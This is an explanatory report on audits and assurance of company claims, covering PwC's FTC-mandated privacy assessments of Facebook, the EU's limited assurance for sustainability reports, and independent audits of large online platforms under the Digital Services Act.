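Facebook hired PwC, the successor to McKesson's auditor, Price Waterhouse. Facebook sent PwC's first report to the FTC with a covering letter that called the work "exhaustive" (Facebook, 2013). Thirteen people had spent 15 weeks at the company's headquarters and held more than 65 meetings to assess a 180-day period. PwC followed the American accountants' attestation standards and gave its conclusion in the positive form, "In our opinion", so the work was not a review.

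In that opinion, "reasonable assurance" describes how well Facebook's controls protected users' information, not how confident PwC was. PwC therefore gave a firm opinion that the controls were reasonably, though not perfectly, reliable.

PwC judged the programme against nine criteria, which Facebook called assertions. Two company lawyers were named as signatories. Facebook did not invent all the wording:

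- Four criteria restated the FTC's order. For example, Facebook had to have employees responsible for privacy and a process for identifying risks.
- Four followed the Generally Accepted Privacy Principles, a framework from the American and Canadian accountants' institutes. They covered notice and consent, use and deletion, security, and disclosure to app developers.
- One covered privacy training and awareness among employees.

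Under each criterion, Facebook listed the controls meant to meet it, and PwC tested them. The controls, the tests and the results fill 56 of the report's 79 pages, and the public version leaves all of them out. Facebook had asked the FTC to keep them confidential because they might help hackers and competitors. The company said the missing parts did not alter the findings, according to *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*, an article from IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

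The published pages still show a good deal about the criteria. The one for app developers allowed Facebook to disclose personal information only for purposes stated in its notice and with the person's "implicit or explicit consent". If the notice mentioned friends' apps and a person had not blocked them, Facebook could treat this as implicit consent to share the person's birthday with a friend's birthday reminder app. An assessor could see Facebook send the birthday to a company the person did not know and still find that Facebook had met the criterion. The FTC had brought its case partly over this practice.

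Facebook's description of its programme also mentions controls for detecting misuse by developers, and gives user complaints and apps without a working link to a privacy policy as examples of warning signs. But a developer who sells people's data can easily post a privacy policy, and people who have never heard of an app will not complain about it. Even if PwC had checked 5,000 apps and found a working link in every one, it would have had little idea how many developers were misusing data.

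PwC gathered evidence through enquiry, observation and inspection, and examined items "on a test basis". Every source it names in the published pages was inside Facebook. Those pages do not show that PwC questioned developers or traced what they did with the data, though the missing test tables might. PwC stated that it had not evaluated whether Facebook complied with privacy laws or with the industry codes it had promised to follow.

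### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known misuse of Facebook's data began with a psychology professor's quiz app. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook's privacy practices found no problems* (2018), nearly 300,000 people used the app, which gained access to the data of as many as 87 million people through users' friends. The professor broke Facebook's rules by passing the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

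Facebook had received warnings about developers before PwC began its work. Gray cites a Guardian article about Sandy Parakilas, a former Facebook employee, who said that in 2011 and 2012 he tried to persuade senior executives to audit developers who were siphoning off data. Facebook's contracts allowed such audits, but he could not persuade the executives.

PwC's *Independent Assessor's Report on Facebook's Privacy Program* (2015) covered the two years to February 2015. The third report, by PwC (2017), covered the next two. CBS News reported that Facebook's executives learned of the misuse in December 2015, ten months into that period, and did not tell the affected users at the time. PwC nevertheless concluded that the controls had worked throughout the two years. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) reproduces the opinion.

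The public learned of this opinion only in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. EPIC (2018), a privacy group, obtained a copy through a public-records request. More than half of its 54 pages were blacked out, and the rest did not show whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. PwC declined to comment. Facebook told the Los Angeles Times that it was "strongly committed to protecting people's information".

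Much of what went wrong was outside PwC's task. PwC was not asked whether apps should be able to collect data from a user's friends, and Facebook's criterion on consent could be read to allow it. Nor was PwC asked to decide whether Facebook had told users the truth about their privacy settings, which the FTC's order dealt with separately.

But PwC did have to judge whether Facebook's controls over developers worked, and a developer's sale or transfer of data on a huge scale was important evidence about that. The public record doesn't show whether Facebook told PwC about the incident. If it did, PwC needed a good reason to conclude that the controls had still been effective, and it may have had one, since a single failure doesn't prove that controls are inadequate. If Facebook didn't tell PwC, then PwC lacked evidence that Facebook's executives already had.

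A later dispute shows how much depended on Facebook's definitions. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that Facebook gave device makers, including Apple and Samsung, special access to profiles. Some could retrieve data about users' friends who believed they had blocked such sharing. Facebook argued that the device makers were "service providers", which the 2012 order exempted from its rules on third parties.

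The accountants' privacy principle on disclosure applies to all third parties. Facebook's version is almost identical but replaces "third parties" with "third-party developers". For service providers, Facebook's criteria required only reasonable care in choosing them and suitable contracts. Facebook could therefore avoid the consent requirement for disclosures to Samsung by calling it a service provider, and an assessor who accepted that label could test every contract without finding a problem.

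### Gray's criticism

Gray argued that such assessments were poorly suited to the problems the FTC usually found. The agency's privacy cases mostly involved something a company had overlooked or had not properly disclosed to consumers. An assessor who starts from management's description of its programme will rarely find what management left out.

Gray quotes a security expert's comparison with a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar, records its height and then jumps over it. The certifier confirms only that the athlete cleared the bar. Another expert distinguishes checking that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords from trying to create an account with a weak password. Gray feared that the "tests" in these assessments were often of the first kind, but she could not tell because of the redactions.

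Her other main examples came from Google, which was under a similar order:

- PwC assessed Google against seven general points, such as having a written privacy programme and employees to run it.
- The published report was 22 pages long, although Google ran many different services.
- It did not mention Google's tracking of people who used Apple's Safari browser, over which the FTC brought a case covering the same period.
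- It contained no sign of a map showing where personal data entered the company, who could use it and where it went next.

Gray also called the opinions circular because PwC based them on "Management's Assertion". This seems too strong. In its opinion on Facebook, PwC uses those words to identify the programme and criteria it was judging, and it states separately that it inspected evidence. The published pages show that Facebook controlled the criteria, but not how much PwC relied on Facebook's word that it had met them.

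Her claim that Facebook's criteria bore no resemblance to the accountants' privacy principles is also overstated, since four of the nine criteria follow those principles closely. A company can significantly alter a respectable standard with small changes, as Facebook's criterion on third parties shows.

Other critics thought the main problem was that people mistook assessments for audits. In *Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments*, Hoofnagle argued that this confusion let the FTC and companies promote assessments as more effective than they were. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* said that an auditor uses predefined criteria, while an assessor certifies compliance with a standard set by the company. It also reported that PwC appeared to concede this distinction to The New York Times.

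Calling the assessments audits would not have solved the problem, because an accountant can apply weak criteria under either name. Gray wrote that a well-designed attestation with enough detail would look "very much like an audit". She proposed that the FTC hire and direct the assessors at the company's expense, set detailed requirements for their work, and make them investigate credible complaints from outsiders.

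### The 2019 settlement

In July 2019 the US government alleged that Facebook had violated the 2012 order, in part by failing to maintain a reasonably designed privacy programme. That allegation is hard to reconcile with PwC's clean opinions. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the case without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on whether they were true.

The case established that a clean assessment would not protect a company from the FTC. In 2015 one of the agency's commissioners, Maureen Ohlhausen, argued in a data-security case that it should not fault a company whose security an assessor had approved. If the FTC had followed that view, Facebook could have used PwC's opinions as a defence.

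A judge approved the settlement in April 2020, and the new terms appear in the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020). They change the assessments in several ways:

| | 2012 order | Order agreed in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Required programme | Five general elements | Ten detailed parts, including yearly checks on developers |
| Evidence | Whatever professional standards require | No finding may rest "primarily" on management's assertions, and the assessor must explain why the evidence is sufficient |
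| Weaknesses | No express duty to list them | The assessor must identify them |
| Information from Facebook | No express duty to inform the assessor | Facebook must disclose all material facts |
| Choice of assessor | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook, with approval from the FTC and a committee of independent directors |
| Reports to the FTC | The first one, then on request | Every one, within ten days of completion |

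The FTC already had the power to approve the assessor when Facebook chose PwC, and that power did not prevent the problems with the criteria. The committee of independent directors is a bigger change because Facebook's managers cannot remove an assessor without the committee's consent. The assessor also meets the committee every quarter, partly without management present.

The more detailed programme probably matters more than the limit on management's assertions. Facebook must now make developers certify each year what they use people's data for, monitor them with manual reviews and automated scans, and act against violations according to their severity. An assessor can test whether Facebook does these things. Under the 2012 criteria, even an assessor who independently checked everything management said could have spent weeks confirming only that apps linked to privacy policies.

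The word "primarily" still leaves room for judgement. An assessor may use management's statements as part of the evidence, and sometimes must, since only managers can explain why they made a decision. Because the assessor must name the evidence behind each finding, the FTC should be able to spot heavy reliance on those statements more easily. The FTC can also demand the assessor's working papers, and the assessor may not withhold them as confidential.

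Facebook must now notify both the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming that an outside company has probably misused the data of 500 or more users. This rule would have covered Cambridge Analytica if Facebook had confirmed the misuse in 2015. But a slow investigation can delay the report, because the 30 days start only when the company confirms the misuse.

The settlement also requires Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and designated compliance officers each to certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and every year that the company complies with the order as a whole (FTC, 2019). A false certification can bring civil and criminal penalties, so Zuckerberg has a personal reason to ask his staff about problems before he signs. But the certifications are the company's own attestations, separate from the assessor's report, and provide no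 independent evidence that the staff's answers are right.

### The first assessment under the new order

The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under the new order, covering the six months to April 2021. Swift (2021) obtained the assessment's executive summary for *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*. Protiviti found the programme's overall structure "logical and appropriately comprehensive", but also found gaps and weaknesses that required "substantial additional work". It wrote that it had not relied on management's assertions. It based its evaluation on principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency.

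Facebook had said since 2013 that its privacy programme had sound foundations, and its managers now accepted that much remained to be done. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021), the company's chief privacy officer for products, wrote that the settlement had improved "virtually every aspect" of its approach. He told the FTC that Facebook was strengthening its privacy office's oversight of product teams, improving its compliance records and automating more of its safeguards.

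Protiviti's report is more informative than PwC's opinions because it describes a programme that is partly built and partly deficient, while a reader of PwC's conclusion could learn only that Facebook had passed. This difference doesn't prove that Protiviti's testing was better, since a new and more demanding programme was likely to have more gaps after six months than an old one after several years.

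Outsiders still can't learn what most of the gaps were, because Facebook and the FTC removed the details from the 230-page report. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* found that they had blacked out even a count of documents. Swift attributes such extensive redactions to a 2019 Supreme Court decision that makes it hard for the FTC to reject a company's claim that information is confidential. The FTC can read the full assessment and press Facebook to fix the problems, but users have to trust that it does.

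## Limited assurance for European sustainability reports

PwC gave Facebook a firm opinion against loose criteria the company had put together itself. Large companies in the European Union have almost the reverse arrangement for their sustainability reports, which describe the companies' effects on people and the environment. The criteria are detailed public rules, the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), but the law requires only limited assurance. Legislators planned this in 2022 as a first stage that might lead to reasonable assurance, but they cancelled the second stage in 2026.

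### The plan of 2022

EU law previously required an auditor to check only that a company had published its sustainability statement. Member states could also require someone to verify the contents.

The European Union changed this with the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD). In its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of a directive, legislators wrote that readers would not find unchecked information credible. They wanted the same level of assurance, eventually, for sustainability reports as for accounts, but gave several reasons for starting lower:

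- Practitioners had no agreed standard for this work, so they might disagree about what reasonable assurance required, especially for forecasts and descriptions in words.
- Companies needed time to improve their reporting.
- The market for sustainability assurance was still developing. Legislators feared that relying on financial auditors alone would concentrate the audit market further, so they let member states accredit other providers.
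- Reasonable assurance costs more, and a gradual start would spread the increase.

The European Commission had until 1 October 2026 to adopt standards for limited assurance. It was then to assess whether reasonable assurance was feasible for auditors and companies and, if so, adopt standards for it by 1 October 2028. Reasonable assurance would become compulsory only once the Commission adopted those standards, but companies could choose it earlier.

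### How the second stage disappeared

The Commission proposed a package of simplifications called Omnibus I on 26 February 2025. Companies had complained about the work of assurance providers. According to the proposal on EU Monitor, the Commission wanted more flexibility over the limited assurance standards and promised to issue guidelines on the necessary procedures by 2026. The European Parliament (2025) thought the lack of common standards was part of the problem and proposed a new deadline of July 2027.

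The final law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), contains that deadline and removes the planned standards for reasonable assurance. The stated reason is "to avoid an increase in the costs of assurance". The recital gives no estimate of the increase and does not claim that reasonable assurance would be unfeasible.

| | Plan of 2022 | Law of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for limited assurance | By 1 October 2026 | By 1 July 2027 |
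| Standards for reasonable assurance | By 1 October 2028, if feasible | None required |
| Companies that must report | Large companies, and listed ones except the very smallest | Companies with more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million |

The last row weakens the argument from cost. The smaller companies would have found reasonable assurance hardest to afford, and the same directive releases them from reporting altogether. Legislators described the remaining companies as "the most able to absorb the costs" of reporting.

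Member states have until 19 March 2027 to put the simplified reporting rules into national law, according to DRSC (2026), Germany's accounting standards committee. The Commission has asked the CEAOB, a committee of national audit regulators, to adapt the international standard for sustainability assurance to EU law. Accountancy Europe's *Audit Policy Update* (2026) lists possible additions, such as rules for "double materiality", under which a company reports both its effects on the world and the world's effects on its finances. The Commission is consulting on the draft until 18 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards*.

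The promised guidelines on procedures had worried the profession. Accountancy Europe (2025), which represents accountants, told the CEAOB that practitioners design their procedures around each company and its risks. A fixed list of tests would make the work cheaper and protect companies from excessive demands. But a practitioner who performed only those tests would still sign a conclusion, even though the work would be close to agreed-upon procedures.

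### One emissions figure at two levels

The IAASB issued the international standard, ISSA 5000, in November 2024. It applies to periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, as ESG Post's *ISSA 5000* reports. In the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ Relevant to European Union* (2025), the board describes the ESRS as suitable criteria for such work. The standard's text, available for example as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), covers both levels of assurance. The main differences are these:

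| Step | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risk | Consider how likely each disclosure is to be materially wrong | Consider separately each way it could be wrong, such as a missing item or an inaccurate one |
| Understand controls | Learn about the company's general approach to control and how information reaches the report | Also study the specific checks on the figures and how the company monitors them |
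| Test controls | Only if the practitioner plans to rely on them | Also if other tests cannot provide enough evidence |
| Compare figures with expectations | Ask about unexpected differences, then decide whether to do more | Set a more precise expectation, ask about differences and obtain evidence for the answers |
| Respond to a suspected misstatement | Do additional work until the matter is settled | Reassess the risk and change the planned tests as needed |

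Suppose a glass factory reports that it released 80,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide by burning gas. Its staff added up meter readings totalling 40 million cubic metres and multiplied by 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per cubic metre. But they left one furnace's meter out of the spreadsheet. That furnace burned another 8 million cubic metres, so the true figure is 96,000 tonnes.

At the limited level, the practitioner might ask how the readings reach the report and then compare the total with last year's. The factory made 200,000 tonnes of glass last year and emitted 88,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 0.44 tonnes per tonne of glass. This year it made 220,000 tonnes of glass, so the practitioner expects emissions of about 96,800 tonnes. The reported figure is 17% lower than expected.

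The practitioner asks why, and the factory manager says new burners have saved gas. If the factory did buy new burners, the practitioner may find this plausible and stop. But if the burners arrived only in December, the explanation fails. The practitioner must then investigate further and would probably find the missing meter.

At the reasonable level, the practitioner treats an incomplete list of meters as a separate risk. They might compare the spreadsheet with a plan of the site and the gas supplier's invoices, which show 48 million cubic metres. They would also find out who checks the spreadsheet and how. If the manager mentions the burners, the practitioner needs evidence of how much gas they saved.

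Checking twelve monthly gas bills takes little time, and a sensible practitioner might do it at either level of assurance. But a sustainability statement contains far more than one emissions figure. The early statements in Accountancy Europe's *ESRS sustainability statements first insights* (2025) averaged 133 pages and covered 46 of the standards' disclosure requirements. A reader won't necessarily know whether the gas bills were among the items the practitioner chose to check.

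More assurance work would add less for some of the other figures. The 2026 directive lets suppliers with up to 1,000 employees refuse requests for information that go beyond a voluntary reporting standard, and lets companies use estimates instead. Even at reasonable assurance, a practitioner could often conclude only that the company had estimated its suppliers' emissions properly. The same is true of forecasts. The legislators wrote in 2022 that a reasonable assurance opinion on forward-looking information would show only that the company had prepared it according to the standards.

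### Whether readers notice the difference

In the experiments described in *Managing Expectations*, nonprofessional investors read sustainability information with either limited or reasonable assurance, in reports written mainly for investors or for a broader public. With both kinds of report, the investors distinguished between the two levels of assurance. Compared with auditors, however, they did not lower their confidence enough when the assurance was limited.

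Other experiments have found weaker effects. In one questionnaire study, assurance made environmental and social reports seem more reliable, but the level of assurance had no significant effect by itself. Readers had more confidence in a leading accountancy firm than in a specialist consultant when the assurance was reasonable, but not when it was limited.

In another experiment, 153 non-expert readers read an environmental report with good or bad results and with no assurance, limited assurance or reasonable assurance. Without assurance, readers found bad results more believable than good ones. Either level of assurance removed that difference. If the groups were equal in size, about 51 people saw each level. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller difference between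 limited and reasonable assurance.

Comparing two standard assurance reports also can't isolate the effect of positive versus negative wording. The reports also differ in the level of assurance and the amount of work they describe, so readers may be responding to any of these differences. A cleaner test would describe the same work to every reader and change only "nothing has come to our attention" to "in our opinion".

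The CSRD may add to the confusion by allowing an auditor who examines both the accounts and the sustainability statement to present the two results in one document. A shareholder can then read a firm's positive opinion on the accounts and, a few pages later, the same firm's negative conclusion on the emissions.

The summary of work should help, but its usefulness depends on what each practitioner writes. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) shows where the summary belongs and what it should generally contain, but leaves the details to the practitioner because they vary with the engagement. For the glass factory, "we did not inspect gas invoices" would tell readers much more than "we compared reported emissions with expectations".

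### The first assured reports

The European Financial Reporting Advisory Group (EFRAG), which drafts the reporting standards, analysed 656 assured statements for its *State of Play 2025* (2025) and 905 for its *State of Play 2026* (2026). Some of the companies that issued them had no legal duty to buy assurance, because Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Austria and Portugal had not put the CSRD into national law by 2024, according to BDO's *Uncovering the Red Tape*. EY's *CSRD Barometer 2026* (2026) found that many companies continued to report voluntarily.

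Almost every company received a clean conclusion. Accountancy Europe found no qualified conclusions in its early sample. In *Unpacking the First CSRD Reports*, the sustainability consultancy Anthesis found one qualified opinion and one company that did not state which kind it had received. Although Anthesis is a specialist in the field, it explained the clean opinions as meaning that the statements "were deemed to be fair and transparent", which is a stronger claim than a limited assurance conclusion supports.

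A clean record like this may mean that the companies prepared good reports, that the practitioners made them correct errors before signing, or that the tests were too light to find the errors. To tell which, inspectors would have to read the practitioners' working papers as well as their conclusions, as the U.S. Department of Labor did for pension audits. Ireland's audit regulator oversees the quality of the practitioners' work for all 20 companies in the first group, according to IAASA's *Observations on Wave 1 CSRD reporting* (2025).

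The early figures on fees are rough. Anthesis says companies typically budget 20% as much for sustainability assurance as for the financial audit, so a company that pays €3 million for its audit might pay another €600,000. TechTarget's *What 50 CSRD reports reveal about year-one compliance* (2026) found that assurance fees rose by more than 50% between the financial years 2023 and 2024. Because companies were adopting demanding new reporting rules at the time, the rise doesn't show how much more reasonable assurance would cost, and neither does the Anthesis figure. Legislators cancelled reasonable assurance because of that extra cost.

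### Limited assurance as a first stage

The argument for starting with limited assurance was strong in 2022. Many companies were collecting some of this information for the first time. If practitioners had needed enough evidence for a positive opinion, they might have had to disclaim an opinion for many of these companies, at considerable expense. Limited assurance at least made someone outside the company question the figures, and an error in an emissions figure is less likely to kill someone than an error in a statement about relief valves.

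By 2026 one of the original reasons for requiring only limited assurance had become weaker. Practitioners had lacked a common standard for reasonable assurance on sustainability information, and ISSA 5000 now provides one. Forecasts and suppliers' emissions are still hard to verify, but those difficulties don't apply to a factory's own gas bills.

Legislators could therefore have required reasonable assurance for some figures and kept limited assurance for the rest. Energy use and emissions from a company's own fuel would be good candidates for the higher level, because meters and invoices provide evidence from outside the reporting team. This would have cost less than reasonable assurance on the whole statement and improved the evidence where that was most practical.

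Waiting longer will not necessarily prepare companies for the higher level. Limited assurance doesn't require the practitioner to test controls, so the glass company could receive ten clean conclusions without learning that nobody checks its spreadsheet for missing meters. For the first stage to prepare companies for the second, practitioners need to examine at least the most important controls and tell each company which ones would fail.

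The 2022 plan was also easy to cancel. Reasonable assurance depended on a feasibility assessment and then on new standards from the Commission, so no company had a fixed deadline. A firmer plan would specify which figures move to reasonable assurance and when, and the change would take effect unless legislators voted to delay it. To give legislators evidence about cost and readiness, practitioners could report to regulators each year how many material errors they had found before signing, which figures they could not yet have supported with a positive opinion, and how many extra hours that opinion would have taken.

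Australia still requires companies' climate reports to move from limited to reasonable assurance. Its auditing standards board, AUASB (2025), adopted ISSA 5000 in January 2025, and a separate standard, ASSA 5010, sets the timetable for the move.

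## Audits of large online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The European Union dropped its plan to require reasonable assurance on sustainability reports, but it already requires that level from the auditors of large online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the providers of services such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the provider has met concrete duties, such as confirming receipt of a user's report of illegal content, and whether it has properly assessed and reduced the risks its service poses to the public. This is the closest working example of a demanding audit of how technology companies manage such risks.

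The European Commission applies these rules to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It had designated 28 such services by the end of August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

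### What the auditor must do

Article 37 of the Act requires the audit, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. The platform chooses and pays its auditor, so the Act includes rules to limit the conflict of interest. The auditor may not sell the company related non-audit services in the year before or after the audit, accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. Even a small outside test of the company's content moderation can count as a related service.

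The company must give the auditor prompt access to data, documents, computer systems, testing environments, staff and premises. It may not influence the auditor's choice of tests or samples. Before the audit starts, it must describe its internal controls and hand over the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance.

The auditor then estimates the audit risk for each duty, which is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion about it. The European Commission divides this into three parts:

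- **Inherent risk** comes from the nature of the service and the duty. A site used mainly by children has a higher inherent risk on child safety than a hotel-booking site.
- **Control risk** is the risk that the company's own controls fail to prevent or correct an error.
- **Detection risk** is the risk that the auditor's tests miss an error.

Accountants often combine the three in a simple formula, which the regulation does not prescribe:

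audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor is checking whether a platform confirms receipt when users report illegal posts. The auditor puts the inherent risk at 60% and the control risk at 50%, and wants an audit risk of at most 5%. The detection risk can then be no higher than 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.5), or about 17%. If the auditor wants to detect a failure rate of 5%, a random sample of 35 reports is enough. If the platform's controls turn out to be useless, the control risk rises to 100%, and the auditor needs 49 reports.

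Sampling works for confirmations because the auditor can count them, but for a duty to assess risks to elections, there is no list of items to sample.

The auditor must always test the company's controls and analyse evidence on each duty, including evidence about algorithms. Direct tests of an algorithm are required only if the auditor has "reasonable doubts" or considers the tests necessary. These tests might include running the system in a simulated environment, collecting data from the live service or trying to defeat its safeguards.

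### The opinions and the missing conclusion

The auditor reaches one of three conclusions on each duty:

- "Positive" means that the company complied.
- "Positive with comments" also means that it complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that do not affect the conclusion.
- "Negative" means that the company did not comply.

The auditor combines the conclusions on each duty into an overall opinion, which is negative if even one conclusion is negative. A platform with 60 duties and an independent 2% chance of failing each one would get a negative overall opinion about 70% of the time. A platform that sends some notices late can therefore get the same overall opinion as one that ignores most of the Act.

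The rules do not provide for a qualified opinion, but some auditors use labels that serve the same purpose. EY's 2024 audit of YouTube, published by Google (2024), uses the label "partial compliance (negative – except for)". The 2025 audit of Google Play, published by Google (2025), has a separate label for partial failures that the company had since fixed.

If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, they must explain why in the report. The regulation does not specify what the overall opinion should then be, and auditors have handled this differently. In 2025, Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating so many of their duties. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports that X received a negative overall opinion for the same reason, although its auditor had reached no negative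 conclusion on any single duty.

A company that receives an audit opinion other than "positive" must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month. It can refuse to follow them if it gives reasons. The company publishes the audit and its response, so outsiders can see far more of these audits than they could of the FTC's assessments of Facebook.

### The first three rounds

EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the four largest accountancy networks, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). KPMG analysed the results of the first two rounds. It audits some of these platforms itself, so it is not neutral, but the underlying reports are public.

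| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

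The share of negative conclusions almost halved, but platforms' compliance may not have improved as much. The percentages exclude duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, and the second round included newly designated services. X also replaced an auditor that had given it negative conclusions, and the new auditor gave it none. Wikipedia kept the same auditor and went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any platform.

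Auditors were much readier to find a breach of a concrete duty than of a vague one. These are KPMG's figures for the 2025 round:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge it | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Take effective measures against those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

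An auditor can establish from a few dozen records that notices were late or missing. To find that a company misjudged its effect on teenagers' mental health, an auditor needs both evidence and a standard for good judgement, and may hesitate to set that standard.

By 1 December 2026 companies had published only some of the third-round reports. In one of them, FTI Consulting found for the second year running that Pornhub did not comply with its duty to protect minors. Pornhub refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy, but FTI rejected that reasoning (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). FTI's audit therefore went beyond checking that Pornhub had documented a decision.

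### Turning a vague duty into criteria

Article 34 of the Act requires platforms to "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" from their services. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health and minors. The Act does not define how much work counts as diligent, or how large a risk a company may leave out.

An auditor can make the duty more specific by dividing it into parts. The Act lists five factors that the company must consider: its recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what each user sees), content moderation, terms of service, advertising systems and use of data. The European Commission adds questions for the auditor about how the company identified each risk in different countries and languages, how it estimated probability and severity, what sources it used, and whether it tested its assumptions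 with the groups most at risk. The auditor must also judge whether the answers were appropriate.

In its 2024 audit of X, FTI looked for an analysis of how each of the five factors affected X's risks, and found basic gaps on recommendations, moderation, advertising and data. X claimed to have assessed its data risks separately but could not produce the document. X had also treated its policy of leaving more borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people only as a safeguard. FTI expected it to consider that leaving the posts up might also create risk. FTI gave negative conclusions on both X's analysis of these factors and its measures to reduce the risks.

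FTI had in effect turned "diligently" into a minimum standard that required the company to analyse every factor on the list, support the analysis with documents, and consider a policy's harms as well as its benefits. Two auditors could apply this standard and get similar results, but a company could meet it with a complete, well-documented assessment that was wrong.

EY's work on the same duty at YouTube stayed closer to the company's own method. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY had inspected YouTube's scoring criteria, thresholds and reasons for each risk rating. EY also checked the recommender's documentation and code against YouTube's public description of the system. The report does not make clear whether EY questioned the scoring criteria or formed its own view of the risks.

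Auditors took a similar approach to new features. A platform must assess a feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. According to Albert, auditors in at least three first-round audits recommended clearer internal policies on when to assess features, but did not say whether the company should have assessed a particular feature.

The difference between checking the process and checking the result is easier to see with a specific risk, such as a video app that keeps showing body-image videos to a vulnerable teenager:

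| Question | Check of the process | Check of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company identify the risk? | Its list of risks includes harm to mental health | Complaints, research and internal data reveal no serious risk missing from the list |
| Did it assess the recommender's role? | The assessment has a section on the recommender | Test accounts receive about as many such videos as the company estimated |
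| Does its safeguard work? | The app has a "not interested" button | Pressing the button substantially changes what the app shows |

For the last check, the auditor could set up 200 test accounts that watch body-image videos for a week, then press the button repeatedly on half of them. If such videos make up 30% of the feed without the button and 28% with it, the safeguard barely works. If the share falls to 3% with the button, the safeguard probably works. The auditor should decide how large a fall is enough before seeing the results.

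Official guidance can supply part of the standard that auditors test against. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, under which asking users to state their age is not sufficient and high-risk content requires age verification. An auditor can test a pornography site against these guidelines much more easily than against the Act's requirement of "appropriate and proportionate" measures.

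### Audit conclusions and the Commission's findings

The Commission has investigated several of the duties that the auditors examined, but in most of the best-known cases the auditor had reached no conclusion. This limits how far the Commission's findings can show whether the auditors missed anything.

| Platform and duty | Audit | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| X, systemic risks | FTI: negative in 2024. BDO: no conclusion in 2025 | Opened an investigation in December 2023, still undecided two years later |
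| X, transparency | BDO: no conclusion in 2025 | €120 million fine in December 2025 |
| TikTok, systemic risks | KPMG: no conclusion in 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach in November 2026 |
| Facebook, reports of illegal content and complaints | EY: no conclusion on several duties in 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach in October 2025, settled by commitments in November 2026 |
| Temu, risk assessment | No published audit by December 2025 | €200 million fine in May 2026 |

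The fine against X concerned different duties from FTI's negative conclusions, so it does not confirm those conclusions. One was the duty to keep a public archive of advertisements, and KPMG notes that X's archive lacked essential data and was hard to use. BDO, the accountancy firm that replaced FTI, had withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation.

KPMG left six provisions out of its 2024 audit of TikTok, covering the assessment and reduction of systemic risks, the protection of minors, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data. All of these subjects later led to a preliminary finding or a settlement. ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* lists preliminary findings on data access in October 2025, addictive design in February 2026, minors in July and the recommender in November. TikTok settled the advertising case in December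 2025.

The November finding concerns the kind of safeguard that test accounts could check. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok did not properly assess how its recommender draws people into repetitive and harmful content, and that pressing "not interested" may not change the feed enough. The algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to their requests to see less, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Comisia Europeană constată preliminar că feed-ul „For You” al TikTok încalcă prevederile*. TikTok can still contest the finding.

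According to Punto Informatico's *DSA*, reporting illegal content on Facebook took between 11 and 20 clicks, and Meta has now promised a maximum of two. Users who appealed against a moderation decision also could not explain why or attach evidence. An auditor could have found both problems in an afternoon by using Facebook on a phone, without advanced testing. In 2024, EY left 14 provisions out of its Facebook audit, including those on reporting illegal content and handling complaints.

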